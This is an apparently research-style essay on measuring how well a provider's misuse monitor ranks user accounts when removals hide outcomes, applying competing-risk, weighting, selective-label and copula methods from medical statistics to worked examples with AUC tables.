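The problem concerns only accounts that the provider removes before it has confirmed any misuse. Such an account is a case if reviewers later find earlier misuse, but misuse may also have gone unnoticed. *Time-Dependent Predictive Accuracy Metrics in the Context of Interval Censoring* addresses a similar problem in cancer surveillance, where some patients start treatment before a biopsy has shown that their cancer has progressed. It assigns each of these patients a probability of being a case, because the cancer could have progressed after the last clean biopsy.

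For all other removed accounts, nobody knows what the user would have done. An evaluator can leave them out, count them as harmless or count them as misuse. In the example below, this choice alone changes a score's AUC from 0.61 to 0.95.

### Ranking with removals and without them

Removal is a competing event when the evaluator wants to know how well a score ranks accounts by the misuse that happens under the provider's current removal practice, because removal prevents the account from misusing the model. It is censoring when the evaluator wants to know how well the score would rank accounts if the provider removed nobody, because removal hides what the account would have done.

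Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, explain the distinction with a trial of a prostate cancer treatment. A man who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer, so his outcome is known if researchers want to know how many men actually die of prostate cancer. If they use the same data to estimate how many would die of it in the absence of other causes of death, his outcome is unknown, and his death from heart disease censors him.

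The two answers can differ greatly. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom received a kidney transplant. They estimated that a 50-year-old had a 34% chance of dying within ten years before getting a transplant, and would have a 59% to 62% chance of dying within ten years if nobody received transplants.

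According to van Geloven and colleagues, only the estimate without transplants can guide the decision to transplant. A patient's risk may be low because doctors routinely treat such patients, and withholding treatment because of the low figure would make that figure wrong. Similarly, a provider deciding which accounts to remove, or which of two monitors to use for that decision, needs to know how well scores would rank accounts if none were removed. The ranking with removals is useful for decisions that take the removals as given, such as where to look for misuse that the removals miss.

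"Without removals" also needs a definition. OpenAI's models refuse more requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, so the evaluator has to specify whether those refusals would continue. Users might also become bolder if they knew nobody would be banned. Van Geloven and colleagues mention the equivalent problem in medicine, where patients may change their behaviour if they know a treatment is unavailable. The most useful definition is probably that the provider leaves the account open without telling users and changes nothing else.

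Researchers often don't specify which question they are answering. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of them, the researchers treated transplants as censoring without explaining what this meant for the predicted risk. For another five, they didn't report how they had handled transplants.

### One score, four AUCs

A monitor gives 10,000 accounts either a high or a low score on day 0. If the provider left every account alone, 40% of the 1,000 high scorers and 1% of the 9,000 low scorers would misuse the model within 30 days. That makes 490 misusers (400 with a high score and 90 with a low one) and 9,510 harmless accounts (600 of them with a high score).

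With only two possible scores, many pairs tie, and the AUC simplifies to

AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2.

The sensitivity is 400/490, or 0.816, and the false-positive rate is 600/9,510, or 0.063. The AUC without removals is therefore 0.877.

Now the provider removes 900 of the high scorers, chosen at random, before any of them has misused the model. Of the 100 that remain, 40 misuse the model and 60 do not. Nothing changes for the low scorers.

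| Removed accounts | Cases with a high score | Controls with a high score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removals | 400/490 = 81.6% | 600/9,510 = 6.3% | 0.877 |
| Left out | 40/130 = 30.8% | 60/8,970 = 0.7% | 0.651 |
| Counted as harmless | 40/130 = 30.8% | 960/9,870 = 9.7% | 0.605 |
| Counted as misuse | 940/1,030 = 91.3% | 60/8,970 = 0.7% | 0.953 |

Leaving out the removed accounts lowers the AUC because this excludes 360 of the 400 misusers that the monitor had detected and none of the 90 that it had missed. The missed misusers rise from 18% of the cases to 69%. Counting the removed accounts as harmless lowers the AUC further because it adds 900 high-scoring controls, 360 of which would have misused the model. Counting them as misuse adds 900 high-scoring cases, 540 of which would have stayed harmless.

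### Which accounts are the controls

Two of these AUCs match standard definitions for data with competing events. Wu and Li (2017), in *Quantifying and Estimating the Predictive Accuracy for Censored Time-to-Event Data*, give formulas for both. Let *V* be the time of an account's misuse or removal, whichever comes first, and let *J* record which of the two it was. The cases are the same in both definitions, namely accounts whose first event by time *t* is misuse. The controls can be only the accounts that have had neither event:

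AUC = P(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ* | *Vᵢ* ≤ *t*, *Jᵢ* = misuse, *Vⱼ* > *t*),

or they can be every account that is not a case, including the removed ones:

AUC = P(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ* | *Vᵢ* ≤ *t*, *Jᵢ* = misuse, and either *Vⱼ* > *t* or *Jⱼ* = removal).

In the example, the AUC is 0.651 with event-free controls and 0.605 with all non-cases as controls. Both correctly describe how the score ranks accounts while removals continue. The 0.651 is wrong only if someone presents it as the AUC without removals. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms (2022)* describes this error in hospitals, where doctors intervene mostly on high-risk patients. Dependent censoring biases an AUC that ignores those interventions.

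A good way to choose between the two control groups is to consider how the score will be used, as *Concordance for prognostic models with competing risks* (Wolbers, Blanche and colleagues, 2014) proposes. If a treatment prevents deaths from one disease but has no effect on other deaths, patients who will die of something else gain nothing from it. A useful score should therefore rank them low, and they belong among the controls. If the treatment affects both kinds of death, event-free patients are a better comparison.

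For a provider, the treatment might be an expensive identity check on day 0. Checking an account that the provider will soon remove anyway is a waste, so removed accounts should be controls. If the provider instead wants to know how the misusers that got past enforcement differ from the accounts that stayed open and harmless, it should use event-free controls.

Wolbers and colleagues' reasoning also explains why 0.605 is the lower of the two. In their illustrations, a score reached high concordance only if it had a strong link to the event of interest and a weak or even reversed link to the competing event. A misuse monitor that triggers removals has the strongest possible link to removal, which is the competing event here.

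For scores that may predict both events, Blanche and colleagues describe calculating a separate AUC for each, with event-free subjects as the controls in both. In the example, the AUC is 0.651 for misuse and 0.997 for removal. A reader who saw both values would be warned that the score largely determines who gets removed.

Both definitions also work at a landmark time, as Wu, Li and Li (2019) show in *Dynamic Prediction of Competing Risk Events using Landmark Sub-distribution Hazard Model*. Suppose that, among the eight accounts from the earlier sections, the provider removed E on day 12 because of its score of 60. In the window from day 10 to day 25, A and C are still the cases, and H is still left out. With event-free controls, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, as before. If E also counts as a control, the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75, because A outscores E but C does not. Counting E as misuse would give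 8/9, or 0.89.

### When removal serves as the label

Counting removals as misuse creates a composite outcome, meaning that either event counts. Van Geloven and colleagues consider this reasonable when the treatment very likely prevented an event that was about to happen, as with emergency surgery on a blocked artery. A provider could make the same argument for accounts it removed while the user was assembling a working attack. The argument doesn't hold for the 900 removals in the example, because only 40% of those accounts would have gone on to misuse the model.

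In medicine, combining two events into one outcome can make a score look worse. Wu and colleagues predicted kidney failure in 1,094 patients, 176 of whom died before their kidneys failed. Their AUCs for kidney failure were between 0.93 and 0.96, but their model for death did no better than guessing. Earlier studies that combined the two events had AUCs of around 0.8, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable deaths had added noise. Counting removals in the outcome instead raises a misuse monitor's AUC, because the monitor causes the removals and therefore predicts them almost perfectly.

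The AUC of 0.953 thus mostly measures how well the monitor's scores match removals that those scores led to. A monitor that assigned its 1,000 high scores at random would have a true AUC of 0.50, but if the provider removed 900 of those accounts and counted the removals as misuse, the measured AUC would be 0.83.

Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so the X-ray helps produce the outcome it is meant to predict. The bias is weaker there than in automatic removal, because surgeons also consider other scans and examine the patient. Human reviewers could also weaken it for a misuse monitor if they sometimes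 overrule the score.

Research on fake accounts has the same problem. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) notes that researchers commonly assume suspended accounts were bots, without knowing how the platform decided to suspend them. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) found that the near-perfect results of many Twitter bot detectors came from the way researchers had collected and labelled the data.

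A platform's own labels can also limit what an evaluation can measure. Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers*, used a week of login records to predict which accounts a large online service would flag as suspicious over the following month. They predicted 51% of the flagged accounts, and 18% of their predictions were correct, meaning that the service's existing system later flagged the account. Halawa and colleagues acknowledge that an unflagged account may still have done something suspicious. Some of the 82% of predictions counted as wrong could therefore have identified compromised accounts that the existing system missed.

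### Comparing a new monitor with the old one

These labels become a serious problem when a provider decides whether to replace its monitor. Suppose the old monitor determined which accounts were removed, and the provider now tests two new monitors on the same 10,000 accounts. The first is exactly as good as the old one, in that it gives a high score to the same share of misusers and the same share of harmless accounts, but its mistakes are unrelated to the old monitor's. The second is perfect, and gives a high score to all 490 accounts that would misuse the model and to no others.

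| Removed accounts | Old monitor | Equally good new monitor | Perfect new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removals | 0.877 | 0.877 | 1.00 |
| Left out | 0.651 | 0.877 | 1.00 |
| Counted as harmless | 0.605 | 0.863 | 0.98 |
| Counted as misuse | 0.953 | 0.679 | 0.74 |

If removals count as misuse, the old monitor easily outscores the perfect one. The perfect monitor correctly gives low scores to the 540 harmless accounts that the provider removed, and the evaluation counts each one as a missed case. A new monitor can do well on this test only by copying the old one, including its errors.

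The other two ways of treating removed accounts have the opposite bias. They make the old monitor look much worse than an equally good new one, because the provider has removed most of the misusers that the old monitor detected. A provider could then replace a good monitor for no reason. An evaluator who has only the logs from the old policy can't avoid this bias by labelling the removed accounts differently. Recovering the 0.877 requires weighting the accounts that stayed open, which works only if some high scorers are among them.

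Medical researchers have found similar results when comparing two tests against an imperfect reference. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the bias in differences between the tests' sensitivities and specificities was often modest. It was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. This is the situation when an old monitor that produced the labels is compared with a new one that did not.

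*Combating Organized Platform Abuse (2026)* describes a new method for finding payment fraud whose precision was only about 17% according to the labels that existed when it flagged the accounts. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts that were checked, and the case notes were consistent with fraud, which suggests that the true precision was much higher. The deactivations alone would be weak evidence because they are the platform's own decisions, but the notes also mention disputed card payments, which are more independent evidence.

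Leaving out removed accounts also hides some differences between monitors. A new monitor's main strength might be separating harmful from harmless accounts among the old monitor's high scorers, so that the provider could stop removing the harmless 60%. Only 100 of those accounts are left to test this on. Researchers who study bail decisions call this problem selective labels, because courts can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels (2026)* constructs an extreme case in which everyone the first model accepts has the same features and the same outcome, so the resulting data can't show how a second model would do on anyone else.

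### Less misuse and a lower AUC

In the example, the AUC falls from 0.877 to 0.651 or 0.605 because the provider acts on the scores, and the more effectively it acts, the further the AUC falls. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in medicine. A model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will collapse, and doctors prevent the collapse with fluids and drugs, so the prediction looks like a false alarm.

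Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this with a published model based on health records. They simulated doctors treating some of the flagged patients who had otherwise gone untreated, and assumed that treatment would prevent some bad outcomes. The measured AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's true performance stayed the same.

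The same thing happens to the 10,000 accounts as the provider removes a larger share of the high scorers:

| High scorers removed | AUC, removed left out | AUC, removed counted as harmless | Accounts that misuse the model by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.877 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.804 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 0.651 | 0.605 | 1.3% |
| 97.5% | 0.549 | 0.500 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.9% |

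The last column is the cumulative incidence of misuse, which is the probability that an account misuses the model by time *t* while removals continue:

*F*(*t*) = P(*V* ≤ *t*, *J* = misuse).

Cumulative incidence explains the strange values at the bottom of the table. When the provider removes 97.5% of the high scorers, 25 remain and 10 of them misuse the model. That is 1% of the original 1,000, the same rate as for the low scorers, so the score no longer predicts who will misuse the model under this policy. When the provider removes all the high scorers, only low scorers can misuse the model, and the score ranks accounts worse than chance.

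If no accounts leave for other reasons, cumulative incidence is just the number of misuse events divided by the number of accounts at the start. Otherwise, the evaluator adds up a contribution from each day with a misuse event:

*F̂*(*t*) = Σ *Ŝ*(just before *tᵢ*) × *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*, over all misuse days *tᵢ* ≤ *t*.

Here *Ŝ* is the estimated probability that an account has had neither event, and *dᵢ* and *nᵢ* are the numbers of misuse events and accounts at risk, as in the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If the provider removed E on day 12, the contributions for the eight accounts are 0.125 on day 6, 0.125 on day 15 and 0.156 on day 25, for a total of 41%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is higher, at 45%, because it treats E as censored.

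For the 10,000 accounts, a Kaplan–Meier estimate that ignores scores would be 130/9,100, or 1.4%. That estimate answers neither question, because the correct figure is 1.3% with removals and 4.9% without them.

Cumulative incidence also helps explain why an AUC has fallen. The AUC may fall just as far whether removals are preventing misuse or attackers have learned to get low scores, but the incidence of misuse should fall only in the first case.

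Under strict conditions, a change in the AUC is enough to show whether a policy works. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that sorts patients into two groups. Doctors previously treated nobody and now treat the high-risk group. If the mix of patients stays the same, a fall in the AUC means the new policy has reduced bad outcomes, and a rise means it has increased them. The example meets these conditions, and its AUC falls from 0.877 to 0.605 when removed accounts count as harmless. Real monitors will rarely meet the conditions, because attackers adapt and providers change several safeguards at once. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn in the paper's 2023 preprint that other policy changes and general trends can distort before-and-after comparisons of outcomes, and this applies to cumulative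 incidence too.

A fall in misuse also does not show that the removals were worthwhile. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction in outcomes from using the model (2020)* points out that acting on alerts can prevent at most as many outcomes as there are true positives at a given time. Here the maximum is 400, and removing 90% of the high scorers prevents 360. It also closes 540 accounts that would have stayed harmless, and neither the AUC nor the incidence of misuse counts these closures. The evaluator should therefore report the cumulative incidence of removal, here 9%, next to that of misuse.

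Cumulative incidence can also overstate the benefit if it counts accounts instead of people, because banned users may return. If a quarter of the 360 would-be misusers came back and misused the model from new accounts, 220 of the original 10,000 users would have misused it, or 2.2% instead of 1.3%.

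## Correcting for removals that the score caused

After the provider removed 900 of its 1,000 high scorers, no way of labelling the removed accounts recovered the AUC of 0.877 that the score would have had without removals. An evaluator can still recover it by weighting each of the 100 high scorers that stayed open to also represent the removed accounts that resembled it. Weighting for users who close their own accounts works on the same principle, but here the evaluator has to model the provider's decisions about which accounts to remove.

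Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, developed the method for medicine, where treatment plays the same role as removal.

### The method step by step

1. Choose the policy under which to judge the score. Here it is "never removed", which means that the provider leaves every account open for the whole period.
2. End the observation of each account when it departs from that policy, on the day the provider removes it. Keogh and van Geloven call this artificial censoring.
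3. Estimate each account's chance of staying open on each day, using everything on record about it up to that day.
4. Multiply these daily chances together, and weight the account by the inverse of the result.
5. Calculate the AUC or the concordance index with the weights.

For step 3, Keogh and van Geloven used a logistic regression with one row per patient per 30 days. A provider could use one row per account per day. The inputs should include whatever influenced the decision to remove an account, such as the latest score, earlier warnings and links to banned accounts, even those that the score under test doesn't use.

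The weight at time *t* is

*W*(*t*) = ∏ 1 / P(*Aₛ* = 0 | *Aₛ₋₁* = 0, *L̄ₛ*), over all days *s* ≤ *t*.

Here *Aₛ* is 0 if the account is still open on day *s* and 1 if the provider has removed it, and *L̄ₛ* is the account's recorded history up to that day. If some users close their own accounts, the evaluator also multiplies *W*(*t*) by the ordinary censoring weight 1/*K*(*t*).

The cumulative/dynamic AUC then becomes

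AUC(*t*) = Σ *Wᵢ*(*Tᵢ*) *Wⱼ*(*t*) 1(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ*) / Σ *Wᵢ*(*Tᵢ*) *Wⱼ*(*t*),

where the sums cover the same pairs of cases and controls as in the ordinary weighted AUC. A case's weight depends on when its misuse happened, because the provider could no longer prevent it after that. The concordance index uses the same pairs as Harrell's index, and takes both weights at the time of the earlier event.

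In the 10,000-account example, each high-scoring account had a 10% chance of staying open, so the 100 that did each get a weight of 10. The 40 misusers among them count as 400 and the 60 harmless accounts as 600. Low-scoring accounts each get a weight of 1. This weighting brings the AUC back to 0.877.

The weights have to reflect when accounts were removed. Suppose half of the 400 high-scoring misusers would act between day 5 and day 15, and the other half after day 15. The provider removes a random half of the high scorers on day 5, then on day 15 removes a random 80% of those still open and free of misuse.

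| High scorers that stayed open | Number | Chance of staying open | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse between days 5 and 15 | 100 | 1/2 | 2 | 200 |
| Misuse after day 15 | 20 | 1/2 × 1/5 | 10 | 200 |
| Event-free at day 30 | 60 | 1/2 × 1/5 | 10 | 600 |

The AUC is again 0.877. An evaluator who gave all 180 accounts a weight of 10, because the chance of lasting to the end was 10%, would give the early misusers five times their correct weight and get an AUC of 0.93.

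The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Exchangeability:** among accounts with the same recorded history, the decision to remove is unrelated to when the account would have misused the model.
- **Consistency:** an account that stayed open behaved as it would have if the provider had applied the "never removed" policy to everyone.
- **Positivity:** every kind of account has some chance of staying open at each point.

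The model for the chance of staying open must also be right.

### Simulated patients and liver transplants

Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients each. A marker raised both the patients' risk and their chance of treatment, and 53% of them started treatment at some point. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers could generate the outcome each one would have had without treatment, and so calculate the true AUC and concordance index. When the assumptions held, the weighted measures matched the true ones. They also showed the loss of discrimination when the researchers added error to the marker.

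Analysing only the subjects who happened to follow the policy overstated discrimination for the "never treated" policy. A patient who dies before starting treatment stays in the analysis, while an equally high-risk patient who survives will probably start treatment and be excluded. The high-risk patients who remain are therefore mostly those who died, which makes the predictions look better than they are.

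Leaving out the removed accounts had the opposite effect in the 10,000-account example, where it lowered the AUC to 0.651, because all the removals came before any misuse. If all 400 high-scoring misusers had acted by day 20, and the provider had then removed 90% of the 600 harmless high scorers, leaving out the removed accounts would have raised the AUC to 0.905. An evaluator therefore can't treat a figure that excludes removed accounts as a cautious estimate.

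Keogh and van Geloven also ran simulations in which positivity or exchangeability failed, or the model for the weights was wrong. Their method was still less biased than the simple alternative in 58 of 64 comparisons, and in 52 of 64 when the treatment and the marker both had stronger effects. The alternative is known to be poor, so this was an easy test, but the remaining bias in the discrimination measures was modest. The datasets also had more events than misuse monitoring usually provides, with an average of 1,122 left after the artificial censoring in the main simulations.

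They then applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. They fitted two models on a random 70% of the records, one to predict the outcome without a transplant and the other to predict it after a transplant, and tested both on the remaining 30%.

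| | Without a transplant | With a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Concordance index | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| AUC at three years | 0.781 | 0.552 |

The same patients are much harder to rank after a transplant, when their predicted risks are rather similar. The figures without a transplant are probably a little too high, because the researchers split the data by record instead of by person. Each patient could have several records, one for every 90 days on the list, so at least 18,000 people must have had records in both parts.

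Liver transplants suit this method because donor organs are scarce. Two equally ill patients may wait very different lengths of time for a suitable organ, so the data contain untransplanted patients who can represent the transplanted ones. A provider can ban any number of accounts, so it may ban every account with a high score and leave no similar accounts in the data to represent them.

Van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven describe an R package, *ipeval*, that handles a decision at a single time, such as whether to remove an account on day 0. It does not handle removals that can come on any day, so an evaluator would have to build the weights for those separately.

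### Why a fixed threshold defeats the weights

If the provider removes every account that scores 80 or more, those accounts have no chance of staying open. The weight would be 1/0, and there is no open account to apply it to. A better model for the chance of staying open doesn't help, because the data contain no outcomes for those accounts.

Software may not warn the evaluator about this. A logistic regression typically returns a small positive chance of staying open for every account, so the calculation still runs and produces an AUC for the low scorers alone. If the provider in the 10,000-account example had removed all 1,000 high scorers, this AUC would be 0.500, because all the low scorers have the same score.

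Leaving just a few high-scoring accounts open only partly corrects for the removals. The table gives the range in which the weighted AUC would fall about 95% of the time if chance affected only which high-scoring accounts stayed open.

| High scorers left open | Weight of each | Likely range of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| None | Does not exist | – |

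A removal threshold can also affect the analysis of scores from before an account reached it. C and G both jumped on day 20, to 80 and 85. If the provider had removed them that day, a landmark analysis from day 10 to day 25 would have lost both, although their day 10 scores were only 35 and 20. Without E and H, the AUC would be between 0.67 and 1.00, depending on what C and G would have done. A window that closed on day 20 would have lost neither, which is another reason to prefer short windows.

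Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluating only policies that a large enough group in the data actually followed, and suggest that describing the policy pragmatically may help. A provider could replace "never removed" with "removed no sooner than two days after reaching the threshold". If its reviews usually take between one and four days, many accounts will have followed that policy. The data can then support an estimate, although it describes a less interesting situation.

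### Bounds when no weight exists

Without usable weights, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest AUC consistent with the data. For the 900 removals, the lowest is 0.605, from counting all the removed accounts as harmless, and the highest is 0.953, from counting them all as misuse. If the provider removed all 1,000 high scorers, the bounds would be 0.450, which is slightly worse than chance, and 0.959, which is nearly perfect.

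With more than two possible scores, the lowest and highest AUC can come from other combinations of outcomes. In the example with C and G, the AUC is highest if neither would have misused the model. An evaluator should therefore search for the combinations that give the lowest and highest AUC, instead of trying only "none" and "all".

Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds a lot. If reviewers read the removed accounts' logs and were confident that 20% to 60% of those accounts would have gone on to misuse the model, the AUC would be between 0.81 and 0.91. That range is precise enough for many decisions, but it is only as reliable as the reviewers' estimate.

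### Whether the assumptions hold for a misuse monitor

On a platform, exchangeability and positivity tend to be hard to satisfy together. If software removes accounts by a fixed rule, the logs contain everything that influenced the decision, so exchangeability holds. But the software removes every account that meets the rule, so positivity fails. If human reviewers decide, some high-scoring accounts stay open, which supports positivity, but the logs may not include the reviewers' reasons, so exchangeability may fail.

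Weighting is accurate only if the removed accounts resembled the spared ones, but reviewers try to remove the accounts most likely to misuse the model. The better they are at this, the more biased the weighted AUC becomes. Suppose they removed 900 high-scoring accounts and spared the 100 that looked most innocent. If 40% of the spared accounts went on to misuse the model and 60% of the removed ones would have done so, the weighted AUC is 0.877 and the true AUC is 0.91.

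Providers can partly fix this by asking reviewers to rate how dangerous an account looks before they decide what to do with it, and adding that rating to the recorded history. If including the rating in the model for the weights changes the AUC substantially, the reviewers knew something that wasn't in the score or the other logged inputs. If the AUC barely changes, exchangeability is more plausible, though the reviewers may still have acted on impressions that a rating doesn't capture.

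Consistency is also a problem when a provider restricts a flagged account instead of removing it, because an account that stayed open under restrictions isn't good evidence of what a removed account would have done without them. The evaluator should treat restrictions as departures from the policy unless the policy's definition includes them.

Removing one account may also change what other accounts do. When a provider closes part of a reseller's network, the traffic can move to the accounts that are still open, which then misuse the model sooner than they would have without the closures. Weighting these accounts by 10 would count the displaced misuse ten times. Analysing each linked network as a single subject avoids some of this problem, if the provider can find the links.

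### Changing how the provider reviews and removes accounts

The surest way to satisfy the assumptions is to deliberately collect the missing observations. The main options differ in how much misuse they allow.

| Design | What the provider learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new score before it drives removals | How the new score ranks accounts that it has not affected | Misuse that the score could have prevented |
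| Vary the time of review | What flagged accounts do while they wait | Some dangerous accounts wait longer |
| Label past logs blind | Misuse that the monitor missed before removal | Staff time and users' privacy |
| Delay some removals at random | What removed accounts would have done next | Additional misuse |

A provider can test a new score before using it by recording the score for every account but hiding it from the software and staff who decide on removals. If the provider has no other monitor, this gives complete outcomes and requires no weights. But for the 10,000 accounts, a 30-day test would allow the 360 misuse events that removing 90% of the high scorers would have prevented.

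If an old monitor keeps removing accounts during the test of a new score, the evaluator still needs weights to compare the two scores fairly. The test also can't measure how users will react once the new score affects them, including determined attackers, who will try to find out what triggers it.

A provider with a backlog of flagged accounts could vary the time of review by taking them in random order. Suppose reviewers clear a queue in four days, finishing a random quarter of the original accounts at the end of each day. An account's chance of still waiting is 1 on the first day, then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so misuse on those days gets weights of 1, 4/3, 2 and 4.

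Reviewing accounts in random order also solves the problem of the reviewers' private judgement. The evaluator can end each account's observation at its review, whether or not the reviewer removes the account. The end of observation then depends on the account's random position in the queue, not on anything the reviewer noticed. However, these data only cover the days before a review.

Randomising the review order doesn't change the number of reviews, but the most dangerous accounts are no longer reviewed first. A sensible compromise is to review the most severe flags immediately and randomise the order of the rest. The resulting AUC applies only to the randomised accounts.

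**Labelling past logs blind.** Reviewers read a random sample of old logs from both removed and open accounts, without seeing the scores or which accounts the provider removed. This finds unnoticed misuse that happened before the removal. It adds no risk of misuse, but staff must read many innocent people's conversations. If 1% of low scorers misuse the model, reviewers must read the logs of 1,000 low scorers to find about 10 cases.

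Logs can't show what a removed user would have done had their account stayed open. Blind reviewers can estimate this, for instance to narrow the bounds, and the provider can test their accuracy on accounts that did stay open. It can give the reviewers the first half of each account's log, ask which users will go on to misuse the model, and compare the answers with the second half.

**Delaying some removals at random.** The provider removes most high scorers immediately but leaves a random sample open for a few days. Exchangeability and positivity then hold by design for those days. Suppose the sample is 100 of the 1,000 high scorers, the delay is three days, and misuse is spread evenly over the month. About 4 of the 100 would misuse the model during the delay, compared with 40 if all 100 stayed open for the full 30 days. Weighting each sampled account by 10 gives an expected three-day AUC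 of about 0.86.

Four events are too few for a precise estimate. If only one account in the sample misused the model, the estimate would be 0.71, and if eight did, it would be 0.90. Repeating the experiment ten times would solve this, but it would allow about 40 misuse events, as many as a single month-long delay. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how much misuse by high scorers the provider observes, and a better schedule can't make up for observing too little.

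A provider could justify such delays only for low-severity misuse like spam, where a few more days do little damage. It could not leave an account open when the user may be growing a pathogen. But an AUC measured on spam is weak evidence of how well the monitor ranks accounts by the risk of severe misuse, so for the most dangerous accounts the evaluator may have only blind labels and wide bounds.

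The damage would be smaller if the model refused harmful requests from accounts in the sample and the misuse event were defined to include confirmed attempts. But people who are refused may give up or rephrase, so refusing changes the behaviour under study.

A random delay also lets the provider measure whether removal works. The provider can compare misuse by people whose accounts it removed at once with misuse by people whose accounts it removed later, including misuse from any new accounts they open. A good AUC is no substitute for this comparison. As *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* explains, some models harm patients when doctors act on them, yet still discriminate well after deployment.

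### Using the removed accounts as well

The weighted AUC ignores everything the provider knows about the accounts it removed. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes a way to use this information when the data contain a treated group and an untreated control group. The method averages two estimates,

AUC = (1 − π) AUC(control group) + π AUC(treated group, reweighted).

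One version of the reweighting fits a model to the control group to predict the outcome without treatment, then uses its predictions to estimate which treated subjects would probably have had the event. For a provider, the control group would be the accounts whose removal was delayed, and the treated group would be the accounts it removed immediately. This version doesn't need outcomes from the treated group, which is essential because removed accounts have none.

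The gain from including the removed accounts depends on how much the provider knows about them beyond the score. In the 10,000-account example the provider has only the score, so the removed accounts would add no information. Given full message histories, the prediction model might distinguish a persistent attacker from a security student with the same score, which would make the estimate less noisy than one based on the delayed accounts alone.

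*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates when each patient would have had the event under the chosen treatment policy, then applies the ordinary measures of calibration and discrimination to those times. If the method were applied to removed accounts, the estimated times would come entirely from a model of how misusers behave. A monitor that made the same mistakes as that model would get an undeservedly high AUC.

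### When the reason for a removal was never recorded

If reviewers act on something that isn't in the logs, the removals are dependent censoring, which weights can't correct. Statisticians can instead assume a particular strength of dependence and calculate the results under that assumption.

The usual tool is a copula, a function that here combines the distributions of the time to misuse and the time to leaving observation into a joint distribution. Kendall's τ measures how strongly the two times are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the accounts that leave earliest are always the ones that would have misused the model earliest.

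Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Practical Evaluation of Copula-based Survival Metrics*, put this idea into three evaluation measures. Where the standard versions use a Kaplan–Meier curve, theirs use the copula-graphic estimator:

*Ŝ*(*t*) = φ⁻¹( Σ [φ((*nᵢ* − 1)/*n*) − φ(*nᵢ*/*n*)] ), over all misuse events by *t*.

As before, *nᵢ* is the number of accounts at risk just before event *i*, and *n* is the number at the start. The function φ determines the type of copula. Setting φ(*u*) = −ln *u* gives the ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve. The Clayton copula, a common choice, uses φ(*u*) = *u*^(−α) − 1, where α = 2τ/(1 − τ).

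For the eight accounts, setting τ = 0.5 gives α = 2. B's misuse contributes (7/8)⁻² − (8/8)⁻² = 0.31, A's (5/8)⁻² − (6/8)⁻² = 0.78, and C's (3/8)⁻² − (4/8)⁻² = 3.11. The sum is 4.20, so the estimated survival is (1 + 4.20)^(−1/2) = 0.44. The estimated probability of misuse by day 30 is therefore 56%, compared with 45% from Kaplan–Meier. The last column of the table gives their version of Uno's concordance index for the day 0 scores, which takes its censoring weights from the same estimator.

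| Assumed τ | Misuse by day 30 | Concordance index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 62% | 0.59 |

Every row fits the eight records equally well. For each account, the logs contain only the time of misuse or the time of departure, whichever came first. E left on day 12, and its record would be the same whether misuse was planned for day 13 or would never have happened. More accounts would not help, because their records would also lack the later time.

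#### How well the correction works

The three measures are a concordance index, a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and the average error in predicted event times. In simulations where the researchers knew the right copula, all three were closer to the true values than the standard versions once the dependence was fairly strong. The improvement in the concordance index was small. With τ = 0.75 and a true concordance index of 0.65, the researchers would expect Harrell's index to be about 0.68 and their own about 0.67.

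They also built more realistic tests from six medical datasets. They kept only patients with known event times, censored some of them artificially, and then hid some of the patient characteristics that had driven the censoring. This time they had to estimate the copula from the data. These are the average errors for hospital deaths in an intensive-care database, before they hid any characteristics:

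| Measure | Standard version | Copula version |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| Concordance index | 0.013 (Uno), 0.007 (Harrell) | 0.021 |

The copula correction improved estimates of the Brier score but worsened estimates of the concordance index, which measures ranking. Across the datasets, Harrell's and Uno's indices were closer to the truth than the copula version more often than not.

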